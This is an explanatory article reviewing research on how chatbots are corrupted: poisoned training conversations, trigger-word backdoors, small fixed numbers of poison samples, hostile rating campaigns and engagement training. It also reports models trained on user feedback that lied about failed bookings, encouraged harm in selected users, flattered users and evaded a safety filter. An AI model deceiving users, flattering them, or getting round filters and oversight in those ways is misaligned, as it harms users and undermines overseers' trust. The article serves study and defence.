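| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 20.7% | 1.1% | 17.2% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 20% | 12.2% | 52.9% | 5.6% | 34.2% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |
| 40% | 35.4% | 66.5% | 8.7% | 42.9% |

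When Virginia Tech announced the research in 2023, it listed among the team's questions whether a chatbot would be toxic 5 percent of the time if 5 percent of its data set was toxic. In this experiment, at 5 percent injection, the chatbots gave toxic replies to about 1 percent of ordinary messages and about 20 percent of toxic ones.

The three versions of the attack gave fairly similar results at low injection rates. At 1 percent injection, toxicity for both chatbots was between 0.06 and 0.2 percent on ordinary messages and between 4.6 and 13.8 percent on toxic messages. The results differed a lot at high rates. At 30 percent injection, DD-BART's toxicity on ordinary messages reached 22 percent in the worst case, but only 1.5 and 2 percent with the other two versions. So even an attacker who gets into nearly a third of all conversations may have little effect on how the chatbot replies to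 ordinary messages.

One feature of the measurement lowers these rates and another raises them. When the program that judged the replies called a comment toxic, it was right 96 percent of the time, but it missed about a third of toxic comments. If it was equally accurate on chatbot replies, the true rates could be nearly one and a half times those in the table. On the other hand, the researchers wanted test messages that were likely to provoke toxic replies, so they chose toxic ones from Reddit threads in which somebody had answered with more toxicity. Milder insults might draw fewer toxic replies.

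### Why abuse brings out more than small talk does

A chatbot learns which replies go with which contexts, so the effect of hostile training data depends on how often a hostile reply follows each kind of context. Suppose the data contains 100 threads, each with five replies from a different user, and one user is abusive in all five. The other 99 users supply 495 polite replies to ordinary contexts. The abusive user's first insult also follows an ordinary context, but the other four follow contexts that already contain an insult. Hostile replies therefore make up 1 in 496 of the replies to ordinary contexts and all four of the replies to hostile ones.

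The polite users can't correct this because their conversations contain no insults, so the chatbot never learns from them how to respond to one. Its earlier training does counteract the effect, which is probably why the toxic messages got toxic replies only 5 to 14 percent of the time at this dose.

With 30 abusive users among the 100, the same count gives about 8 percent hostile replies after ordinary contexts. Measured rates at 30 percent injection ranged from 0.6 to 22 percent. The count therefore explains why the two kinds of message differ, but it doesn't predict how toxic a given chatbot will be, which also depends on the text of the attack and the chatbot's earlier training.

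This pattern would make corruption easy to miss. At 1 percent injection, a company that tests its new version with friendly questions would see one or two bad replies in a thousand, and might reasonably attribute them to chance. The bad replies would mostly go to people who were rude first, but also to someone who swears at the chatbot because it lost their booking, or who pastes in an abusive message and asks how to answer it.

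Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot resisted better than DD-BART because Facebook had fine-tuned it on conversations chosen to show empathy, knowledge and personality. This is plausible, since a chatbot trained on many kind replies to small talk has more to unlearn. But the experiment can't separate the effect of this fine-tuning from other differences between the chatbots. BlenderBot was nearly three times as large, and the researchers retrained it with different settings. They adjusted DD-BART's weights after every 8 pairs and BlenderBot's after every 128, so DD-BART received 16 times as many adjustments, though each was smaller.

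BlenderBot's advantage was also mostly limited to ordinary messages. Under one version of the attack, it did worse than DD-BART on toxic messages. At 30 percent injection, 43 percent of its replies to those messages were toxic, compared with 31 percent of DD-BART's. Training on empathetic conversations may teach a chatbot to respond kindly to friendly users without teaching it how to respond to abuse.

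### Toxicity that waits for a word

Weeks and colleagues also tested a triggered attack, which security researchers call a backdoor. The attacker tries to make the chatbot turn toxic only when a particular word comes up, and could choose a word that a certain group of people is likely to use.

At 1 percent injection, the main version of this attack hardly worked on either chatbot. DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75 percent of messages containing the trigger at 10 percent injection, and to 90 percent at 30 percent injection. Without the trigger, its toxic reply rate at 30 percent injection was 3.3 percent, compared with 22 percent after the untargeted attack. BlenderBot was again harder to corrupt. Its toxic reply rate with the trigger stayed under 10 percent until the researchers switched to hostile messages that a defender could spot more easily. With those messages, the rate reached 99.5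 percent at 30 percent injection.

Chatbots seem to be harder to attack in this way than programs that only sort text into categories. The researchers cite earlier work in which a trigger worked on such programs more than 99 percent of the time when attackers had poisoned 10 percent of the training data. One likely reason for the difference is that the attacker here wrote only one side of each conversation and could not control the chatbot's replies.

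A successful triggered attack is nonetheless harder to detect than ordinary corruption. Testers who insult the chatbot will see it insult them back, but they have no way to guess a trigger word the attacker picked.

### Cleaning the conversations first

Weeks and colleagues tested four defences. The first two removed toxic pairs before training, one using their own toxicity classifier, a program that labels text as toxic or clean, and the other using Perspective, a moderation service from Google. The third, a double filter, also checked each reply before the user saw it. The fourth kept the toxic pairs but labelled them, so that the researchers could later ask the chatbot for clean replies.

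The table shows how often each chatbot gave a toxic reply to toxic messages at 30 percent injection. An adapting attacker knows about the filter and disguises the hostile messages to get past it.

| Defence | DD-BART, simple attacker | DD-BART, adapting attacker | BlenderBot, simple attacker | BlenderBot, adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.8% | 40.1% | 33.8% |
| Filter before training | 5.9% | 36.7% | 2.2% | 15.8% |
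| Filter before training (Perspective) | 10.9% | 31.0% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Filter before training and on replies | 5.4% | 18.2% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Label toxic pairs | 6.6% | 33.5% | 2.1% | 16.4% |

The double filter cut DD-BART's toxicity from 60.5 to 5.4 percent against a simple attacker, but toxicity was still 18.2 percent against an attacker who adapted to the filter. The filter did better on ordinary messages, where only 1.7 percent of DD-BART's replies were toxic even with the adapting attacker.

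The results against the simple attacker probably overstate how well the filters work. The researchers used the same classifier to clean the data and to judge the replies, so a type of abuse that it didn't recognise could get into the training data, appear in the replies and still be counted as clean. For the adapting attacker, they retrained the classifier that judged the replies to recognise the disguised messages, which makes those figures more trustworthy.

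The filter also had an advantage because its training examples resembled the attacker's messages. When the researchers trained a filter on insults alone, the share of hostile messages it caught fell from 97 to 70 percent for DD-BART and from 96 to 60 percent for BlenderBot. Perspective caught only 17 percent at its recommended threshold, so the researchers set a stricter one.

Filters stopped the triggered attack more easily than the untargeted one. The double filter cut the share of DD-BART's replies to the trigger that were toxic from 90 percent to zero, and kept it to 13 percent when the attacker adapted. The chatbot has to see the trigger and the abuse together many times to connect them, so a filter can prevent the connection without catching every message. In the untargeted attack, any abusive message that gets through still teaches the chatbot something about answering abuse.

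### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated ordinary users were always pleasant. Real users sometimes swear when they are happy, quote abuse they have received, or lose their temper for a turn or two before apologising. Some of this would add toxicity even without an attacker. Real conversations might also protect the chatbot by including examples of users responding calmly to insults, which the simulated conversations lacked. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how using artificial conversations affected their results.

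They also ignored which accounts the conversations came from. A real company could notice that a few hundred accounts produce most of the abuse and exclude all their conversations from the retraining data, however well each message is disguised.

The experiment's largest gap is probably that it covered only one cycle of retraining. After a bad cycle, the chatbot would insult some ordinary users, who would insult it back. Because the chatbot learns from the human side of conversations, these retorts would go into the next round of training. This feedback loop could keep making the chatbot more hostile after the original attackers had left. But the effect of a bad cycle could also fade as new polite conversations come in. A single cycle can't show which is more likely, or whether a small, steady stream of abuse adds up over months.

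Update cycles are also getting shorter. Cursor's coding model can get new weights every five hours, which leaves little time to notice an attack before the next update. A model can even update during a chat. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* that this raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 13 percentage points across four open models, although the update disappears when the chat ends.

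### Larger models and quieter harm

Several of the same researchers later repeated the basic test on a larger model. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BART, BlenderBot and LLaMA-2-Chat, a Meta model with 7 billion weights that had already received safety training. They mixed toxic pairs from existing collections into polite conversation. Their injection rate is the share of pairs that are toxic, not the share of threads affected, so their percentages aren't exactly comparable with those from 2023.

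At 30 percent injection, the rate of toxic replies to toxic messages rose from 4.6 to 14.2 percent for BlenderBot, from 2.5 to 22.8 percent for BART and from 8.8 to 50.8 percent for LLaMA-2-Chat. LLaMA-2-Chat was the largest model and the only one with this kind of safety training, yet it ended with the highest rate, so neither size nor safety training was enough to protect a model from what it learned afterwards. The results don't prove that larger models are more vulnerable, because the researchers used a different fine-tuning technique for LLaMA-2-Chat.

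They also tested less obvious kinds of harm: agreeing with a toxic remark, giving a prejudiced opinion, and overlooking signs that a user is in distress. Only 10 percent of the training pairs were of these kinds, yet the chatbots gave such replies to between 60 and 80 percent of the matching test messages, up from between 10 and 13 percent. Warmly agreeing with a conspiracy theorist would be one of these less obvious harms. The three models seem to have learned agreement much more readily than abuse, perhaps because agreeing is close to what a helpful chatbot already does.

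Filters did worse on these kinds too. LLaMA-2-Chat gave harmful replies to 60 percent of the test messages without any filter, 52 percent with Perspective, and 44 percent with the best of three filters. A remark such as "you're right, they do run everything" contains no word for a filter to catch and is harmful only because of what "they" refers to.

All three models gave toxic replies to ordinary messages about zero percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for DD-BART in 2023. This is probably because many of the toxic pairs now came from conversations that were already hostile, so the models were rarely trained on an insult that followed a pleasant remark. When Cheruvu and colleagues reran the 2023 attack on DD-BART, with the adapting attacker and no defence, the model again gave toxic replies to ordinary messages, this time in 14 percent of cases, and to toxic messages in 55 percent.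 The earlier finding therefore holds up, at least when the same group repeats the attack with the same code.

Users may not have to be abusive to make a retrained model worse. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a mix of benign and biased users, collected about 20,000 conversations, and retrained the assistant on these and the users' feedback. When 10 percent of the users were biased, the model became measurably less honest, meaning that under pressure it more often contradicted what it otherwise said was true.

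In a separate test, the researchers mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary fine-tuning data. When 1 percent of the examples were wrong, honesty fell by 25 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and by 8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the original models. None of this measures hate speech, but it is relevant to chatbots that learn from dialogue because the damage spread from one subject to others, and a slur filter would have passed every one of the wrong examples.

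### Does the share matter, or the number?

Trolls would need to produce a million hostile conversations to make up 1% of a training set of 100 million, which is beyond most groups. If corruption depends on the number of hostile conversations rather than their share, a large service has much less protection.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text for the largest model, which was trained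 on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to learning from conversations. The trigger made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and barely changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly.

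Anthropic's main experiment does not show that 250 rude conversations can corrupt any chatbot. It tested a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that more harmful ones may be harder to plant. Each poisoned document was also about 1,700 tokens long, while a chat message may have 20. In the triggered attack in the 2023 experiment, adding roughly 240 toxic replies to DD-BART's training data, a 1 percent injection rate, had almost no effect, while adding about 1,200 made it give toxic replies to around half or more of the messages containing the trigger.

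The 2023 experiment can't show whether the share or the number of hostile examples matters for ordinary toxicity, because the training set was always the same size and the two rose together. The reasoning about contexts suggests that it depends on how often ordinary users type similar messages. They almost never type an attacker's trigger, so a million extra polite conversations wouldn't teach the chatbot how to respond to it, and the number of poisoned examples should matter. But everyone says hello, and each polite answer to a greeting helps offset the hostile ones, so the share should matter for greetings. Insults probably fall in between, since they appear in some ordinary conversations but not many. If this is right, a large service is fairly unlikely to become rude to everybody, but could much more easily learn to be vicious on one rare subject.

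More clean conversation may make a triggered attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name came up. With those examples alone, it never did. After the researchers added 20 times as many clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German 72 percent of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't. They suggest that the contrast with clean examples lets the model learn that the name determines the language. The attack still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and adding unrelated clean data did not strengthen it.

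A company that discovers an attack therefore can't count on diluting it by mixing in more clean text. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean text afterwards did slowly weaken a trigger they had planted. How fast it weakened varied with how the poisoned examples had been spread through the earlier training, and they could not find a rule for how long a company would need to continue this training.

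## What happens when a chatbot is trained on user ratings or engagement?

When a chatbot is trained on ratings, users can corrupt it by clicking the thumbs-up when it produces something hateful. They don't have to write the abuse themselves, as they would to corrupt it through its training conversations. They may also corrupt it without meaning any harm, since people may click the thumbs-up simply because the chatbot agreed with them.

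### How a rare reply becomes a common one

In preference training, each reply y gets a score r(y), called its reward. Most replies never receive a rating, so companies usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rating a reply would get. They then adjust the chatbot to earn a higher average reward, but penalise it for moving far from the old version, so that it keeps its other abilities. The best new model is the one that maximises

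average r(y) − β · KL(new ‖ old)

KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average of log(new p(y) / old p(y)) over the new model's replies, y. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this change.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the solution:

new p(y) = old p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of old p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula holds because the quantity to maximise can be rewritten as a constant minus β · KL(new ‖ target), where the target is the formula's right-hand side. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best new model is the target.

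Suppose people ask a chatbot why their town flooded, and 1 percent of the time it blames a secret plot. Users like the conspiracy answer, so it gets r = 1, and every other answer gets 0. With β = 0.25, the rule multiplies the conspiracy answer's probability by exp(4), or about 54.6, raising it from 0.01 to 0.546. The other answers keep their combined 0.99. Dividing 0.546 by the total of 1.536 gives a new probability of about 36 percent. If the company then uses this model as the old one in a second round with the same rewards, the probability rises to about 97 percent.

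The formula describes the best possible result, and actual training may stop well short of it. For example, a company that samples four replies to a question has only about a 4 percent chance of seeing a 1-in-100 reply. The example also assumes that everybody likes the plot and that the company doesn't reward accuracy or safety. The result depends heavily on β too. With β = 1, the first round would raise the probability only to 2.7 percent. The second jump happens only because the company penalises distance from the new model. If it kept penalising distance from the original, the answer's probability would stay at 36 percent.

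A weak preference can have the same effect if it lasts. If one user in ten loves answers that blame the plot and the others don't care, those answers earn an average reward of 0.1, and one round raises their probability from 1 to about 1.5 percent. Testers would probably miss that, but after twelve such rounds the chatbot would blame the plot more than half the time.

The rounds form a feedback loop because users can rate only what the chatbot shows them. At first, about ten of every thousand people who ask about the flood see the plot. After one round, about 360 do, so many more of the next ratings are about the plot. The average reward may also rise because people who find the answer absurd leave while people who like it come back. But the same loop can remove a bad reply. If users vote the plot down (r = −1), one round cuts its probability from 1 percent to about 0.02 percent.

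### One user's votes

Someone attacking a chatbot with ratings can't write its replies. The training rule multiplies a reply's old probability, so votes can't help a reply that the chatbot never gives. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got around this by telling a model to flip a coin and say one of two things about the wag, an invented animal. On heads, it was to say that the wag is an animal from the African jungle that likes apples. On tails, it was to say that the wag is not a recognised species. The attacker votes for the false sentence whenever it comes up and against the true one. In a stronger version, the prompt also ends with "What is a Wag?", so that the model connects the false sentence with the question.

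The researchers, most of them at MIT, simulated the votes rather than attacking a live service. They mixed 200 of the attacker's ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on all of them. They then asked about wags without mentioning a coin. The model chose the false description in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions before training and 65 percent afterwards. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. On a live service, one person's votes would therefore have changed the answer for users unaware of the attack.

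The attack also worked with false financial news, such as a claim that the S&P 500, an index of American shares, had dropped 9 percent. After the attack, the model chose the false headlines 81 percent of the time, up from 34 percent. A hundred of the attacker's ratings were enough to have a clear effect, and the rate was still 73 percent when the researchers mixed the attacker's ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones. Souly and colleagues had found the same pattern with poisoned documents, whose number mattered more than their share of the training data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings don't cancel the attack because they are about other topics.

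However, the attack did much worse when the model had to answer freely than when it saw the false answer as a multiple-choice option. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40 percent of them from the attacker, the model went back to its old answers about wags and the news. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, the model gave the false answer 16 percent of the time. The attack also had a much smaller effect under a different method of preference training, at 11 percent on multiple-choice questions and 5 percent on open ones.

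Computer code was an exception. The researchers voted for programs that don't check whether they are connected to the right server, a mistake that allows eavesdropping. With only 200 hostile ratings, the model made this mistake in 60 percent of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues think this was easier because the model could already write the program both ways, and the votes only had to make the unsafe way more likely.

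"LLM Hypnosis" didn't test hate speech. Hate speech might resemble the paper's insecure code more than the wag, its made-up animal, since a model trained on the web already knows how to write it. But a model with safety training may refuse when the attacker's prompt tells it to flip a coin and repeat a slur on heads, and then the attacker has nothing to upvote. Prejudice in polite language would probably be an easier target.

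### Learning whom to please

Users can also teach a chatbot bad behavior unintentionally. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over several rounds. Each round used new conversations with the latest version. Other language models played the users, who talked about their temptations, tried to book trips, considered doing something harmful for the first time, or asked political questions.

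The researchers had these users reward the chatbot for pleasing them in the moment. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users to take drugs, steal or become violent, and telling people that failed bookings had gone through. In the political conversations, it guessed the user's opinion from the question and agreed. It already tended to do this before training, but by the end it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views.

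In the conversations about temptations, the researchers then made only 2 percent of the users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and nearly everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had described the 2 percent as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even without those descriptions. The chatbot can be this selective because the rule applies separately to each context. If something in a message reveals what kind of person wrote it, the model can raise a reply's probability for that person alone.

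A company could easily miss such a change. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy often showed no difference after training, and none at all when only 2 percent of users rewarded harm. Adding examples of safe behavior, up to 75 percent of the training data, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful encouragement. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but the booking assistant learned to get past this filter. Instead of lying about failed bookings, it tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather.

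Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, also learned harmful habits. But the researchers chose how the simulated users would vote, and they acknowledge that these votes don't represent real users in every setting. In the political conversations, every user rewarded agreement. The experiment therefore shows how training on such votes changes a model, but it doesn't measure how common they are among real users.

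### What real users reward

One example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began releasing on Thursday, 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished the release the next day, and by Sunday it was clear that the new version flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, which reduced the problem, and started to bring back the old model on Monday.

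The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to memory and the recency of the data, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked good on its own. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

Users' approval influenced the decision to release the update as well as its training. Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. Asking users whether they like a model won't reveal that it flatters them if they like being flattered.

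OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish how much each change contributed, so the incident can't be attributed to the ratings alone. The incident also involved agreement with users, not hate speech. But a chatbot that fuels users' anger regardless of its target could also agree with a bigot.

An experiment at Meta isolated the effect of ratings better. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart from the user. About one reply in a thousand did. The researchers then made three versions of a 70-billion-weight chatbot, varying only how much this prediction counted alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned real users to one of them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

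The version with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the version with none. Its tone was more cheerful, and the increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also scored 16 percent lower on helpfulness. Users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye too early. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and in some conversations the chatbot said "bye" every turn.

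These users made the chatbot sweeter rather than more hateful. But the reward model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because people seldom respond to a refusal with a heart. The researchers tried to filter out such cases, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. A chatbot that refuses less often is easier to lead into hateful text, even if nobody has rewarded hate.

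The evidence on conspiracy theories is more worrying. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to analyse conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In some, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations examined carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

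Ratings were above average even when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief because of Claude. Some of these users believed that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and most expressed no regret. Ratings were much lower when users regretted something, such as sending a message that Claude had written for them. Users won't give a thumbs-down for harm they don't notice, and someone who now believes in a conspiracy thinks the chatbot has helped.

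The comparison is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical Claude. The ratings may partly reflect gratitude for Claude's patience. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to value helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to distort the user's beliefs or make the user's decisions, and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest did not clearly raise or lower the share of harmful ones. Anthropic's training signal was therefore less biased than the users' ratings, but it didn't correct the problem.

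### Training for engagement

Engagement is a looser measure than a rating because it may include clicks, replies, shares or time spent, whether or not people liked what they saw. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when models compete for an audience. For each of 1,024 news articles, a model wrote two social media posts, and 20 simulated readers with different life stories each picked the one they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the winning posts and, in a second version, also on the readers' comments. They did the same with election statements and sales pitches.

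The table shows the results for the version with comments. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the trained model did no better than the original. The other columns give the share of texts that GPT-4o marked as containing disinformation.

| Model and task | Win rate against the original | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
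| Llama-3.1-8B, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, represents a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. Llama's disinformation fell even though its posts became more popular, so competing for attention doesn't always make a model less truthful. The paper's summary also pairs a 4.9-point gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, but these results come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively.

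"Disinformation" here includes small errors, such as a trained model giving the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. The finding closest to hate speech is probably the increase in populism, which the researchers define partly as setting "us" against "them". After training, one candidate's statement warned of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", while the original had only called the candidate a defender of the Constitution. The share of populist statements rose from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama.

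El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. Populism rose again for both models, by an average of 19 percent. On average, election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behavior in social media posts fell slightly, so the populism result is more reliable than the disinformation result. Real people have judged only the sales pitches, and they preferred the trained model's version in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. The researchers point out that real readers of a news post might know a claim is false and mark it down.

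None of these tests measured toxicity, but *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) did. In it, a model revised its social media posts to attract more engagement. With its earlier posts in its context, the model made the next ones more controversial, and toxicity rose along with engagement. Only C changed, but a company that later trained on the most engaging posts would put their toxicity into θ.

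### When users and chatbots confirm each other

In most of these experiments, the users' tastes stay fixed while the chatbot adapts to them. In reality, a chatbot can also change its users' beliefs, which then affect the next round of training. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop can leave a whole population confidently believing something false.

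When a chatbot is trained on what its users say and prefer, people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that an election was probably rigged, and the company trains the next version on that feedback. The new version repeats the claim. The user takes this as independent support and becomes more certain, and the following version is trained on the user's more certain statements.

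Qiu and colleagues turned this into a model in which N − 1 people and one chatbot estimate an unknown number. The chatbot gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the chatbot's belief a weight λ₂. If

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

then each round amplifies the group's errors faster than new observations can correct them, and the group settles on a wrong answer. Below this threshold, it finds the right one. With 100 people, the group goes wrong if both weights are just over 0.1, so nobody has to trust the chatbot very much. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything that the chatbot might learn from other sources.

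The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 AI agents, each holding an opinion from a Reddit debating forum, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. A central AI "authority" read and summarised all the opinions, and the agents updated their views. After 200 rounds, the agents had moved close to one end of the opinion scale on all four topics tested. The authority read the opinions in its context, so the simulation didn't include preference training. The agents also followed instructions on how much to trust the authority, and real people may be more stubborn.

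Researchers studied about 740,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT models. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages tended to drop when a new version replaced an old one, but over the whole year it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

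Ideas can become less varied without becoming more extreme. For example, variety would fall if everybody stopped believing in a Jewish conspiracy. But the loop could entrench a hateful belief that was already popular, because nothing in it favours kind beliefs over cruel ones.

### Would the public vote hate down?

Users' votes didn't turn a chatbot hateful towards everybody in any of the rating experiments, and there is good reason to expect that a broad public would prevent this, since most people don't want to see slurs. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the rule that raised the flood plot from 1 to 36 percent would make an unpopular reply almost disappear.

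But a chatbot is most likely to give a hateful reply to people who invite one, and they are more likely than most to approve of it. Suppose 2 percent of all users would give such a reply a thumbs-up, worth +1, and 98 percent a thumbs-down, worth −1. If everybody saw it, its average reward would be −0.96 and training would soon eliminate it. Among people who type "immigrants are vermin, right?", however, perhaps 80 percent would like it, which makes its average reward 0.6. With β = 0.25, one round of training raises the reply's probability in that context from 1 to 10 percent, and a second raises it to about 55 percent. These numbers are invented, but Williams and colleagues found the same kind of split between users when 2 percent of theirs rewarded harm.

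The public's protection also depends on which reactions the company counts. Meta's heart experiment treated every reply without a heart the same, whether the user was bored or disgusted, so a hateful reply could do no worse than a dull one. If a company counts comments as engagement, angry comments may even benefit a hateful post.

A separate safety reward can outweigh the votes. If it subtracts 1 from the score of any hateful reply, the total in the example falls from 0.6 to −0.4, and the chatbot gives that reply less often, even to people who want it. This works only if the safety model identifies the reply as hateful, which is harder with friendly agreement than with a slur. The public may not vote down such agreement either, since Claude users whose conversations risked distorting their view of reality were more likely than average to click the thumbs-up.

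## Can a chatbot drift within a conversation, with no retraining?

A chatbot's output can also change within minutes in a single conversation, without any change to its weights. If a user types "immigrants are vermin, right?" and the chatbot partly agrees, its next reply will depend on that partial agreement as well as on what the user types next. After hours of conversation, the chatbot may behave quite differently from how it did in the company's tests.

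### How one reply leads to the next

The context, C, grows with every turn. Leaving out memory, a chatbot draws its third reply from

y₃ ~ p(y | s, u₁, y₁, u₂, y₂, u₃; θ)

Here s stands for the company's standing instructions, u₁ to u₃ are the user's messages, and y₁ and y₂ are the chatbot's own earlier replies. The user's messages set the framing. "Why do they hate us?" assumes that "they" do, and a direct answer will tend to assume it too. The earlier replies matter because one accommodating answer makes the next more likely. The model continues a text in a way that fits what came before, as people's writing usually does, and a person who has just said "you have a point about them" rarely follows it with a flat denial.

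Some invented numbers show how much this can do by itself. Suppose a chatbot goes along with a hateful remark 5 percent of the time if its last reply pushed back, and 60 percent of the time if its last reply went along. If x is the probability that it goes along now, the probability for the next turn is

0.6x + 0.05(1 − x)

Starting from 5 percent, this gives a risk of 7.8 percent on the second turn, 9.3 on the third and 10.1 on the fourth, levelling off at about 11 percent. The risk more than doubles even though the user has not become any more hateful. If it keeps climbing through a long conversation, something else must be contributing, such as a user who pushes harder or a model that becomes less resistant each time it complies.

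Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that models that at first refused harmful requests often complied when an adversary persisted. They suggest that the models' own earlier concessions may be part of the reason.

### How far do stated opinions move?

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models a set of questions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then repeated the questions. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 percent after ten rounds of debate with another model. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2 percent after it read political texts from the opposing side.

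These percentages measure how often a model switched sides, not how far its views moved. Each question offered two options, such as supporting or opposing a statement, and GPT-5 switched sides on 54.7 percent of the questions. When the researchers instead had it rate its agreement from 0 to 100, its ratings moved an average of 29 points away from its original side.

Half of the debate questions were moral dilemmas. The other half were requests that one model would accept and another would refuse, which the researchers chose so that the models would disagree. Models may easily change their answers to such borderline questions. A model that tossed a coin each time would change half of its answers without any debate, and the headline figures do not subtract the changes that come from asking twice. But chance can't explain all of the changes. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with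 facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent of its answers, well above the 50 percent expected from coin tosses.

Some of GPT-5's changes may have been towards caution, so they don't necessarily mean its answers got worse. Claude 4 Sonnet refused many of the risky requests, and Geng and colleagues note that this made it more likely to convince the other model that a request was harmful. Claude changed only 24.9 percent of its own answers after a debate.

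For the reading test, the researchers used texts by or about 14 political and historical figures, half conservative and half progressive, and cut each text off at 80,000 words. They asked the models 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control, abortion and single-use plastics. Many of Grok's changes cancelled each other out. Its share of conservative answers fell by about 15 percentage points after progressive texts and rose by only about 2 points after conservative ones. When models looked up material themselves, they changed fewer answers (1.7 to 10.8 percent), perhaps because they collected short excerpts rather than whole books.

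The models seem to have picked up the general outlook of these texts more than their particular arguments. When Geng and colleagues hid up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, the shifts did not consistently shrink. If hateful text works the same way, a long thread full of contempt for one group could affect a chatbot's answers on subjects nobody in the thread had mentioned. The researchers did not test this, and none of their questions measured hatred.

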